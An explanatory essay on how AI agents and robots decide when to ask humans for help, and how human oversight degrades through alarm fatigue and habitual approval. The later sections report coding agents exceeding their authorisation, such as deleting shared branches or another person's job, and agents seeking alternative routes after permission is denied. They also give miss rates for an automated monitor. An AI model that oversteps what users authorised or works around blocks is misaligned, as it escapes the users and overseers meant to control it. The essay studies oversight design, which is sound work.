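A system can attach a degree of certainty to each piece of advice instead of guessing it from behaviour. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) represents an opinion by belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. This distinguishes a teacher who thinks the chance is even (b = d = 0.5) from one who has no idea (u = 1), whereas a single probability of 50% could mean either.

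The system then merges the opinion with the agent's policy. Suppose the arm is equally likely to take any of four routes to the shelf, and the owner says one of them is bad. If the opinion has no uncertainty, the arm's chance of taking that route falls from 25% to zero. With an uncertainty of 0.5 it falls to 16%, and with 0.8 only to 22%.

The test was a grid of ice with holes in it. One person gave advice about a few squares before training began, and the table shows how often the agent reached the goal in 10,000 attempts:

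| Uncertainty | Advice on 10% of squares | Advice on 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 8,908 | 7,576 |
| **0.2** | 8,608 | 4,657 |
| **0.4** | 4,727 | 1,718 |
| **0.8** | 1,908 | 629 |
| **No advice** | 607 | 607 |

Even very uncertain advice usually helped. But the experimenters set the uncertainty themselves, and the advice didn't get worse as they raised it. The results therefore show how much an agent loses by distrusting good advice, but not whether people's own statements of certainty would protect it from bad advice. A wrong answer given with no uncertainty would be especially harmful, because the arm would never try the safe route again.

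People may also find it hard to quantify their uncertainty. Dagenais and David recommend deriving it from something measurable, such as how far a question is from what the adviser knows. In one experiment, two people advised from opposite corners of the grid, and their uncertainty grew with distance from their corners. The agent reached the goal 7,552 times when each person advised on 10% of the squares.

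### Limiting what a weak teacher can do

A cautious driving teacher may stay behind a slow car for ever. If the teacher takes over whenever the learner acts differently, the learner can never overtake. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, propose a method called TS2C in which the teacher takes over only if the learner's action looks clearly worse:

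V(s) − Q(s, a) > ε

Both values are the teacher's own estimates, and a is the learner's intended action. Suppose ε is $1 and the owner would carry a vase slowly, which the owner values at 50 cents. If the arm plans a quick swing, the difference is $9.52 and the owner takes over. If the arm plans to slide the vase along a foam track, which the owner values at 20 cents, the difference is 30 cents and the arm may go ahead. Unlike importance advising, this rule ignores terrible actions the arm isn't planning.

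If the value estimates are accurate, shared control earns at most ε / (1 − γ) less than the teacher alone, which is $10 when ε is $1 and γ is 0.9. Many small tolerated mistakes can add up to this loss, so a low threshold ε matters most in long tasks.

The teacher also takes over when several estimates of Q disagree, a sign that the learner is in a situation the teacher doesn't know. So the teacher gets control where their estimates are least reliable. This makes sense if the teacher can get back to a familiar situation, as a driver often can, but an owner who has never handled cracked glass can't.

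In a driving simulator, Xue and colleagues used teachers from early, middle and late stages of training. The TS2C learner reached a similar level with all three and outperformed the weaker teachers. With importance advising, or a rule that intervened whenever the teacher's and learner's actions differed, the middling and weak teachers limited the learner's performance. The learner also had more crashes and lane departures during training under these methods. But all the teachers were programs whose expected returns the system could estimate from rewards, and a person can't supply those estimates (V and Q) for every movement.

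*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, by Xue, An and Yan, is based on the idea that people can more easily judge a request for help after it has been made. After each request, the person says whether it was justified, takes over for a fixed number of steps, and says whether this rescue went better than the previous one. A separate network learns from these judgements when to ask. The agent doing the task never copies the person's movements and is only penalised for the action just before each request, so it can't learn bad habits from clumsy steering. The remaining weakness is that nobody judges the moments when the system should have asked for help but didn't.

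### When people's corrections are inconsistent

Human corrections are often poor, as the takeovers recorded for Q-OIL showed, but they can still be worth copying in some states. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) find those states with a method called SiLRI, which estimates how much people's actions vary in each state. Training pulls the robot towards people's average action where they nearly always do the same thing, and the robot relies on its own estimates of reward where their actions vary widely.

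Suppose the owner always lowers a vase onto an open shelf at about 5 cm per second. If the arm moves at 12, it is much faster than the owner, so training pulls its speed back toward the owner's. But suppose the owner fits a vase into a narrow gap at anywhere from 2 to 14 cm per second. Then 12 is within the owner's range, and training leaves the arm free to try different speeds.

Two operators, one skilled and one not, trained a robot to push a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator averaged 99 steps to complete the task, and the other averaged 125. SiLRI's success rate settled at around 74% across the two operators. HG-DAgger, which imitates all corrections, averaged 63% after an hour and varied much more between operators. On a harder task, hanging a decorative knot on a hook, SiLRI reached 100%, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated.

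As in the sorting experiment, people can be consistent and still be wrong. If they all sorted by colour, SiLRI would copy their mistake. The method also constrains the robot less where a task needs high precision, because people vary most there. As a result, the robot experiments most freely where a small error is most likely to break something.

Zhao and colleagues found that the timing of corrections mattered too, since a robot that gets help with every minor mistake comes to depend on it. They gave operators this procedure:

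1. Control the robot for the whole of the first three to five attempts.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, leave it alone until the attempt times out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, step in earlier on the next attempt, where the error begins.
4. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

The researchers limited how far the robot could move, and admit that operators can't follow the procedure strictly. The procedure is reasonable for plastic copies and perhaps for mugs, but step 2 has to be left out for a vase. The procedure also changes what the records mean, because a trigger that learns from takeovers would treat the errors in step 2 as acceptable unless the operator marks them as deliberate.

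### Measuring how often the teacher is right

A teacher's confidence is how sure they say they are or appear to be, and their accuracy, q, is how often their advice works. The owner can estimate q by testing the teacher's past advice on weighted plastic copies, with sensors that register when a real piece would have broken. One surviving copy proves little, so the estimate is the success rate over many answers.

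Suppose the owner gives 100 answers and says each time whether they are sure. The last column adds one failure and one success to each count, so that a short run without failures doesn't produce an estimate of zero:

| Owner's answer | Answers | Breaks | Estimated q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sure, mug** | 70 | 1 | 2.8% |
| **Sure, cracked vase** | 10 | 3 | 33% |
| **Unsure, mug** | 15 | 2 | 18% |
| **Unsure, cracked vase** | 5 | 1 | 29% |

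Over all 80 sure answers, the break rate is 5%. An arm with a 10% chance of breaking a cracked vase would ask because of that figure, and would probably make a break more likely. The owner's confidence is informative for mugs but not for cracked vases. Ten answers are still very few, as three breaks in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It is sensible to run more trials or consult the restorer, and to repeat the test from time to time, because practice and tiredness both change a person's accuracy.

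A record of how often each has been right also helps when the agent and teacher are both sure but disagree. Suppose exactly one of two grips is safe. The arm is 90% confident in grip A, and its past confidence has matched its results. The owner chooses grip B. If the owner is right 80% of the time in such cases, the odds for A fall from 9:1 to 9:4, so A still has a 69% chance of being safe. If the owner is right 95% of the time, that chance is only 32%.

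This calculation assumes that the arm and its owner make mistakes independently. An arm that learned its grips from the owner has probably also learned some of the owner's errors, so it should treat agreement with the owner as weak evidence.

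## Keeping requests within human attention

A teacher's accuracy also depends on how many requests they have to answer. An agent that asks more often misses fewer dangers, but it can leave the teacher with too little attention for the requests that matter.

### When most requests are false

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. Its trigger catches 90% of the dangerous actions and also fires on 5% of the safe ones. The teacher gets about 517 requests, and only 18 of them (3.5%) involve danger. If the designer can cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% without missing more dangerous actions, the teacher gets about 68 requests, and 26% of them involve danger.

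The share is low because dangerous actions are rare. If 2,000 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the trigger with 5% false alarms would be right in 82% of its requests. In *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues deliberately stopped training a simulated robot early, so that it chose badly in about 8% of states. Their best trigger flagged 83% of those states and 9% of the others, so about 45% of the flagged states needed help. If only 20 in 10,000 states were bad, less than 2% of the states flagged by the same trigger would need help.

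Designers often accept false alarms because a miss can do far more harm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and describes its side effect, the "cry wolf" phenomenon, in which operators respond to alarms more slowly and less often. The rule for when a request is worthwhile, p > q + c/L, omits this effect. It includes the burden c of the present request, but a false request can also raise q, the chance of a loss, for later requests.

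The size of the effect varies. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers were slower to move over after one false warning, but a second false warning did not slow them further. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, care providers responded to more alarms when the thresholds suited the patient and fewer alarms sounded. By contrast, participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

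### Approving without looking

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people read these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one routine prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

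Applied to the triggers above, these rates show how a sensitive trigger can defeat itself. Suppose the teacher stops 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 requests and 5% of those that come later, and the dangerous actions arrive evenly:

| Trigger | Requests | Dangerous actions flagged | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catches 90%, 5% false alarms** | 517 | 18 | 1.1 |
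| **Catches 90%, 0.5% false alarms** | 68 | 18 | 2.5 |
| **Catches 70%, 0.5% false alarms** | 64 | 14 | 2.0 |

The trigger in the last row flags fewer dangerous actions than the trigger in the first row, but the teacher stops almost twice as many dangerous actions when it is used. Most dangerous actions still go ahead in every row.

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it used the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

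Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of actions if only 20 in 10,000 were dangerous. The planted command is better evidence of carelessness. About 62% of users have at some point told the agent to stop asking about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 80 of the 290 reports it analysed involved automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

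Reviews of finished code show a similar but smaller change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, in which case more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable.

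*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped reviews under time pressure. It warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than preference. A trigger trained on past approvals could therefore stop requesting review of the actions that people no longer check.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a set capacity. Each further request lowers the reviewer's reliability by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, reliability falls to 50% by the 50th request.

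| Requests before tiring | Safest share of actions to review | Dangers missed at that share | Dangers missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| **25** | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| **50** | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse in each case, but this result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. About two-thirds of the 125 test actions were dangerous or needed approval, so 64% is not a sensible target for ordinary work.

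### Rare signals and long watches

Psychologists have studied similar lapses since the 1940s. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews this work, beginning with Norman Mackworth's experiments, in which people watched or listened for occasional brief signals. Participants detected fewer signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. An owner who watches an arm all afternoon therefore needs breaks more than reminders to pay attention.

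Researchers disagree about why people miss more signals over time. People may become worse at telling signals from everything else, more reluctant to report what they notice, or more likely to stop looking. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate together. One explanation is that people start by expecting too many signals, then respond less often as they learn how rare the signals are.

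The rarity of targets strongly affects how people respond, even when they haven't been watching for long. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on people searching images for targets. When targets were rare, people were more inclined to answer that none was present, but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners showed no reliable difference from novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests that publication bias has inflated the average.

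Feedback can make this bias worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned the right answer after every image, probably because the answers kept confirming that targets were rare. If the arm gives its owner the feedback "that was safe" after each of 499 false requests, the owner may become less careful.

Planting test cases is a more promising method. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, only 10% of which contained one. Mixing in 50 test displays that all contained a T, and showing people where it was after they answered, helped them find more of the Ts in the original displays without many false alarms. When people searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the tests.

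The arm could likewise sometimes ask permission to make a quick swing with a vase when it has no intention of doing so. These tests might keep the owner alert to bad vase requests, but they would probably do little to help the owner catch a request that endangers a lamp. They also use some of the owner's attention, which they are meant to protect.

### The time a person needs to take over

A careful teacher can still respond too late. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking input. Across 520 cases, the study means averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres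 in 2.72 seconds and about 550 metres in 19.79 seconds.

Takeover times are also skewed, with some drivers needing far longer than average. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend giving each driver

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer allows for errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre. Across the studies compared, the buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time. Many experiments gave drivers 7 seconds in total, but the studies' recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds.

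More warning time isn't always better, because drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The agent should still ask early, since a request made once a piece of glassware is falling is useless, but it should also say what it expects to happen.

### Sharing one person among several agents

When one person supervises several agents, each request can delay the others. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how to assign a few people to many learning robots. They ran tests with 100 simulated robots and a physical test with four arms and two remote operators. Their best method's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the simpler methods.

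*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers software agents that each lack one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search old records for it or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a person a question and carry on while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The goal is to minimise the combined penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

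Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If p is the chance that the records contain the answer, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p at 60% and α at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the sixth only 2%. An agent that has sent its question and has no other work should keep searching while the person is away as long as

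q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Here η is the cost of the person's answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that the person is available in a given period, and c is the cost of a search. The left side is the average saving from another search. If η and w are both 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the agent should stop searching after five failures. With these values, it should send the question immediately if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if it costs 8.

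An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the agent works, whereas searching for the answer would take time away from that work. An agent with nothing else to do loses less by searching first. In one example, adding one unit of work raised the chance that the person would have to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent could withdraw its question if it found the answer first. Asking few questions is therefore not always a sign of a good system.

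The order of answers also depends on which other agents are waiting. Wang and colleagues give an example with three tasks:

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 75% |
| **B** | 1 | 10% |
| **C** | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for a total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, for a cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65, because A can search in the meantime and will probably succeed, leaving the person free for C. No fixed score for each task could produce both orders.

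Wang and colleagues' method calculates exactly how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, then uses these delays to choose what every agent should do. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible. It cost 18% less on average than always asking and 29% less than searching once before asking. A simpler version that ignored the delays between tasks was only 1.24% above the lowest cost, so coordination added little with so few tasks. With 48 tasks, the full method cost 12% less than the simpler version.

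Another test of the method used language-model agents to choose suppliers and a script to play the person. The agents made all 640 choices correctly, so only the timing of searches and questions affected the cost. When searches were expensive and the person was rarely available, coordination saved an average of 11% compared with the simpler version, though results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. It saved nothing when searches were expensive and the person was always available.

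The model assumes that all answers are correct and that no agent acts on a guess. It also measures delay but leaves out damage. An arm can search for a missing fact, but it won't find permission to move an heirloom in the records of earlier moves. If only the person can resolve the requests and the agents have no other work, the person should start with the request that costs the most per minute of delay. If an arm has a 1% chance per minute of losing its grip on a $500 vase, the expected loss is $5 a minute, so the person should answer it before an arm waiting beside a mug.

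### Requests that arrive together

Average request rates can hide dangerous peaks. Suppose one operator supports 20 driverless cars, each car sends one request an hour, and each answer takes a minute. The operator is busy a third of the time. If all the cars send requests at once, the last one waits 20 minutes for its answer. Setting the trigger to meet a target average rate doesn't prevent this, because cars that run the same software tend to be uncertain in the same situations.

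A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 led to a backlog of requests for human help from Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat unlit traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, and the surge in requests caused delays that added to congestion. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters on their way to two fires.

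Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. After the power cut, it began giving cars information about outages so that they could cross unlit junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests just when many cars need help. Whether it is also safer depends on how often a confirmation had changed what a car did.

### Making each request count

Grouping requests reduces the number of interruptions. If the owner needs 60 seconds to turn to the arm and 10 seconds to answer each question, ten separate requests take 700 seconds and a group of ten takes 160. This works only for requests that can wait, so the arm could save questions about where to put the mugs but not one about a loose grip. The owner should answer risky items individually, since a single "approve all" button would make it easy to miss a bad request. When 20 cars send the same question, one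 answer could serve them all, but a wrong answer would affect all 20.

A request should also show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 reports to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show the code inside the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. An owner learns much more from "Swing the $500 vase quickly? It has a 2% chance of breaking" than from "Swing item 14 at speed 3?"

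People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This doesn't show that they were better at spotting danger in plans, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste. One decision about a plan can also replace dozens of prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the forms of oversight that agent platforms have adopted, along with letting people change proposed actions and flagging irreversible ones. If the arm finds a crack in a vase after the owner has approved its plan for the shelf, it should ask again before lifting that vase.

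### When nobody answers

The designer must also decide what the agent does if no answer comes. Silence should not count as approval, because the person may not have seen the request. In Crockett and colleagues' small study, seven people supervised a simulated robot while playing a card game. When the robot was unsure, it beeped and waited for the person to choose a move. It reached its target an average of 24 times in two minutes, compared with 19 when people had to notice problems themselves. Waiting was safe in this study because nothing happened to the robot while it stood still.

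Other agents have to make waiting safe before they ask. If a robot arm has a 3% chance of dropping a $500 vase while it waits for its owner, the expected loss from holding on is $15. If it can set the vase down on a padded surface with a 0.2% chance of breaking it, the expected loss is $1, and the owner can then take as long as they like.

A moving car can't simply freeze. Liang and colleagues describe systems that begin to slow down when they ask the driver to take over. During the power cut, Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park. A car that stops in the middle of a junction may keep its passenger safe but block an ambulance, so the default has to protect other people too.

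Software agents can often continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, as in Wang and colleagues' model. But *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that coding agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. An agent that is refused, or gets no reply, should therefore not try to produce the same result by other means. A robot arm that gets no answer about swinging a vase should not push it along the shelf instead. It can leave the vase on the padding, put away the mugs and send the question to a second person.

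## Language-model agents that ask before acting

A language-model agent that operates a computer can type almost any command, so nobody can list its dangerous actions in advance, whereas a robot arm that carries glassware has a limited range of movements. Unlike a broken vase, which is a loss however it happens, the harm from an agent's action also depends on what the user authorised. The same command to delete a folder is right if the user asked for it and may be a disaster if the user meant another folder. The agent can therefore be unsure whether an action will work, whether it is allowed to take it, or both.

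A language model's confidence is also harder to measure. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it writes gives a score for the whole sentence, but this score falls sharply as the sentence gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, a three-token instruction scores 73% and a twelve-token one scores 28%, even if both describe the same action. A designer can instead have the model state its confidence as a number, but that number may be badly calibrated.

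### Asking when more than one option survives

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of comparing answers of different lengths by turning each decision into a multiple-choice question. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps for a robot, labelled A to D, and the system adds E for an option not on the list. The model then chooses a letter. Each answer is a single token, so the probabilities of the five letters can be compared directly.

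KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which works as follows:

1. People mark the correct option in a set of example situations, and the system records the probability the model gave it.
2. The system sets a threshold that the correct option reached in the required share of examples, with a small correction for the number of examples.
3. In a new situation, it keeps every option that reaches the threshold.
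4. The robot acts if exactly one option is left. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the designer wants the right option to survive 90% of the time and has 19 examples. The method ranks the 19 recorded probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 18th as the threshold. If that is 0.25, a robot with a plastic bowl and a metal bowl in front of it would behave like this:

| Instruction | Microwave the plastic bowl | Microwave the metal bowl | All other options together | Result |
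|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Place the plastic bowl in the microwave"** | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | Acts |
| **"Place the bowl in the microwave"** | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.14 | Asks which bowl |

The method works even if the probabilities aren't calibrated. If the model often gives the right option a low probability, the threshold falls, more options pass it, and the robot asks more often. Poor confidence estimates therefore take up more of the person's time but don't make the robot less reliable. In tests with simulated and real robots, KnowNo reached the chosen success rates with 10–24% less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

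The 19 examples might be unusually easy, which would make the threshold too high. Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and aim slightly above the target. With 400 examples, a designer who aims for about 93% can be 99% sure of getting at least 90%.

For tasks with several steps, the system scores each example by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the example scores 0.3. Longer tasks have more chances to include a low probability, so their threshold is usually lower and the robot is more likely to ask for help at each step.

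The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly and that new situations come from the same source as the examples, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another. Like good calibration, the guarantee holds only on average. If 5% of instructions involve a $500 vase, the robot could get every one of them wrong and still succeed in 90% of tasks, so those instructions need their own examples and a stricter target.

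### A score or a question at each step

A robot's next step can often be reduced to five options, but an agent using a phone must choose an exact point to tap on a changing screen. *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains such an agent to output a confidence score from 1 to 5 with every action. If the score is below a threshold, the agent hands the step to a person.

The training scores came from GPT-4o. At each step, an existing phone agent proposed an action, and GPT-4o proposed its own and scored the agent's. When the score was below 5, the system carried out GPT-4o's action instead, so the run could continue past the mistake and reveal later ones. The researchers checked and refined the recordings, then trained the agent to reproduce both the actions and the scores.

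On test tasks with unclear instructions, pop-ups and other complications, OS-Kairos completed 88.20%, compared with 14.29% for the agent it was built from. The original agent got 61% of single steps right, which gives it only a 14% chance of completing even a four-step task if the errors are independent. OS-Kairos had also learned from corrected recordings of similar tasks, so some of the gain may come from better actions rather than from asking for help at the right time.

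The scores also depend on the critic's accuracy. GPT-4o completed only 39% of the test tasks when it worked alone, although as a critic it had an extra tool for reading the layout of the screen. A score of 5 means that the action fits the task, but it doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. An agent could be rightly confident that a button deletes an account without knowing whether the user wants it deleted.

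Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, object that an agent with a bare confidence threshold stops without explaining why and leaves the person to operate the screen. Their agent asks a question in words, then uses the answer to carry on. They train it to recognise four kinds of situation that call for a question:

- **Missing information:** the instruction leaves out something the agent needs.
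- **Several choices:** more than one option fits the instruction.
- **Sensitive actions:** a tap could, for example, give an app the user's location.
- **Abnormal conditions:** a pop-up appears or the connection fails.

Each training example becomes two exercises. In the first, the agent sees the instruction and the screen, and must name the situation and write the question. In the second, it also sees the question and the person's answer, and must choose the action. A later reinforcement learning stage gives half the reward for the situation and question, and half for the action.

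Existing models identified the situation correctly in 47% to 61% of test screens, and the trained agent did so in 80%. The next table shows how often each agent chose the right step. The comparison model is the one with the best overall score among those without this training:

| Situation | Best existing model | VeriOS agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Several choices** | 16.67% | 47.62% |
| **Missing information** | 21.43% | 73.21% |
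| **Abnormal conditions** | 50.00% | 84.09% |
| **Sensitive actions** | 77.78% | 94.12% |
| **Normal** | 71.95% | 70.12% |

The agent improved most where only the user had the answer. It still failed in more than half of the cases with several choices, and the percentages for missing information come from only 14 test screens. More than half of the screens contained a problem, far more than in everyday use, so the test is a poor measure of how many needless questions a user would get in a normal day.

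Training mattered because models don't automatically use answers well. When Wu and colleagues added correct questions and answers to the prompt, one untrained model's success rate in normal situations fell from 37.80% to 30.49%.

### Questioning an expert

People's answers can also be incomplete. In the game Minecraft, an agent that needs stone may wander the surface without finding any. An experienced player might tell it to "dig down" without mentioning that it has to make a pickaxe first.

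Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, put a second language model between the agent and the expert. Their system, AHCE, learns how to ask for help but uses a simple rule for when to ask. A sub-task fails if it takes too many steps, and the agent asks after more than three failures in a row. The second model then reasons about the problem, sends the expert a question, reads the reply and asks again until it can write a complete plan. It learned this through reinforcement learning on multi-step general-knowledge questions, none of them about Minecraft.

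Success rates rose by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on the hardest ones. The rule suits the game because a failed search for stone wastes only time. But an agent that deletes the wrong folder completes the sub-task on its first attempt, within its step limit, so the failure count stays at zero despite the damage.

### Handing over to a stronger model

Asking a person takes time, so some systems pass difficult work to a more capable and more expensive model instead. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a model should do this partway through an answer. Let b be the chance that the first model's finished answer will be right, s the chance that the stronger model's will be, c the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong answer and k the cost of each further step. With T steps in total and t already taken, the first model should hand over when

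b < s − c/L + (T − t)k/L

Without the last term, this is the glassware arm's rule written in terms of success instead of failure. The last term adds the work that handing over would save.

Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, the stronger model is right 95% of the time, handing over costs $5 and each step costs 2 cents. With 100 steps to go, the weaker model should hand over if its chance of success is below 92%. With no steps left, the threshold is 90%. This rule compares handing over now with finishing alone. Shaikh also derives a better policy that allows for waiting, because a few more steps may show whether the answer is going well.

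The policy depends on the accuracy of b, the estimated chance of success. Shaikh's system learns to estimate b from past answers marked right or wrong, because a model's raw uncertainty about its next token is only indirect evidence of whether the whole answer will be right. Shaikh also proves that the policy's extra cost is limited by how far b is from the true chance of success. The main danger is overconfidence. If the model estimates 97% at the end but is right only 60% of the time in such cases, it finishes alone for an average loss of $40, when handing over would have cost $10.

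A first test used a small coding model that could hand over to a larger one. Two of Shaikh's three predictions held. One was that handing over partway through an answer would give better results for the same cost than deciding after the answer was complete. The test used one fixed threshold, so it didn't test the policy that allows for waiting.

A stronger model can find a mistake in a program, but it may be no better than a weaker one at identifying which folder the user meant. The agent still has to ask the user about permission.

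Even for questions of skill, a low chance of success doesn't show where help would work. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) took 1,864 recorded runs by two agents on three sets of tasks. At every step before the last, they tried four kinds of automated help, such as a critic's feedback or an action from a stronger model, and let the agent continue to the end. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

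Given one failed and one successful run on tasks with simulated apps, a classifier that combined 14 measures of uncertainty could identify the failed one up to 73% of the time. But no single measure reliably found the step where help was most useful. For one kind of help, the best measure's ranking of the steps typically had a correlation of only 0.15 with the ranking by actual benefit. Needless help also did harm, as help at a random step lowered the scores of successful runs by an average of up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

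Li and colleagues then trained a trigger on the measured effects of help and limited how often it could disturb runs that would have succeeded. The trigger raised scores in all 12 combinations of task, agent and timing, by an average of 7.8 points. The best of five earlier triggers based on uncertainty did better in only one combination. None of the help came from people, whose advice might have different effects.

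### How one coding agent sorts its actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that doesn't rely on its own confidence to decide what needs review. It sorts actions by what they could do:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Reading or searching files, and actions the user has chosen to allow always** | Goes ahead |
| **Editing files inside the project** | Goes ahead, because the user can review the changes later |
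| **Everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project** | Goes to an automated check |

A separate language model checks the agent's actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons more carefully and makes the final decision. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something it should block.

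The check treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. In another, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

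When the system blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The system stops the agent and brings in the user only after 3 blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session. If no user can respond, it ends the session instead.

Anthropic tested the check on actions from its own employees' sessions, including 52 in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere:

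| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary actions blocked** | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| **Real overstepping missed** | 6.6% | 17% |
| **Artificial data leaks missed** | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of real overstepping that gets through. If 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, adding the second stage prevents about 808 false alarms but lets through about two more dangerous actions. If each missed action does $500 of damage, the second stage is worth having only if a false alarm costs more than about $1.29. Since the agent usually needs just one more attempt after a false alarm, a user working on something valuable might prefer the first stage alone.

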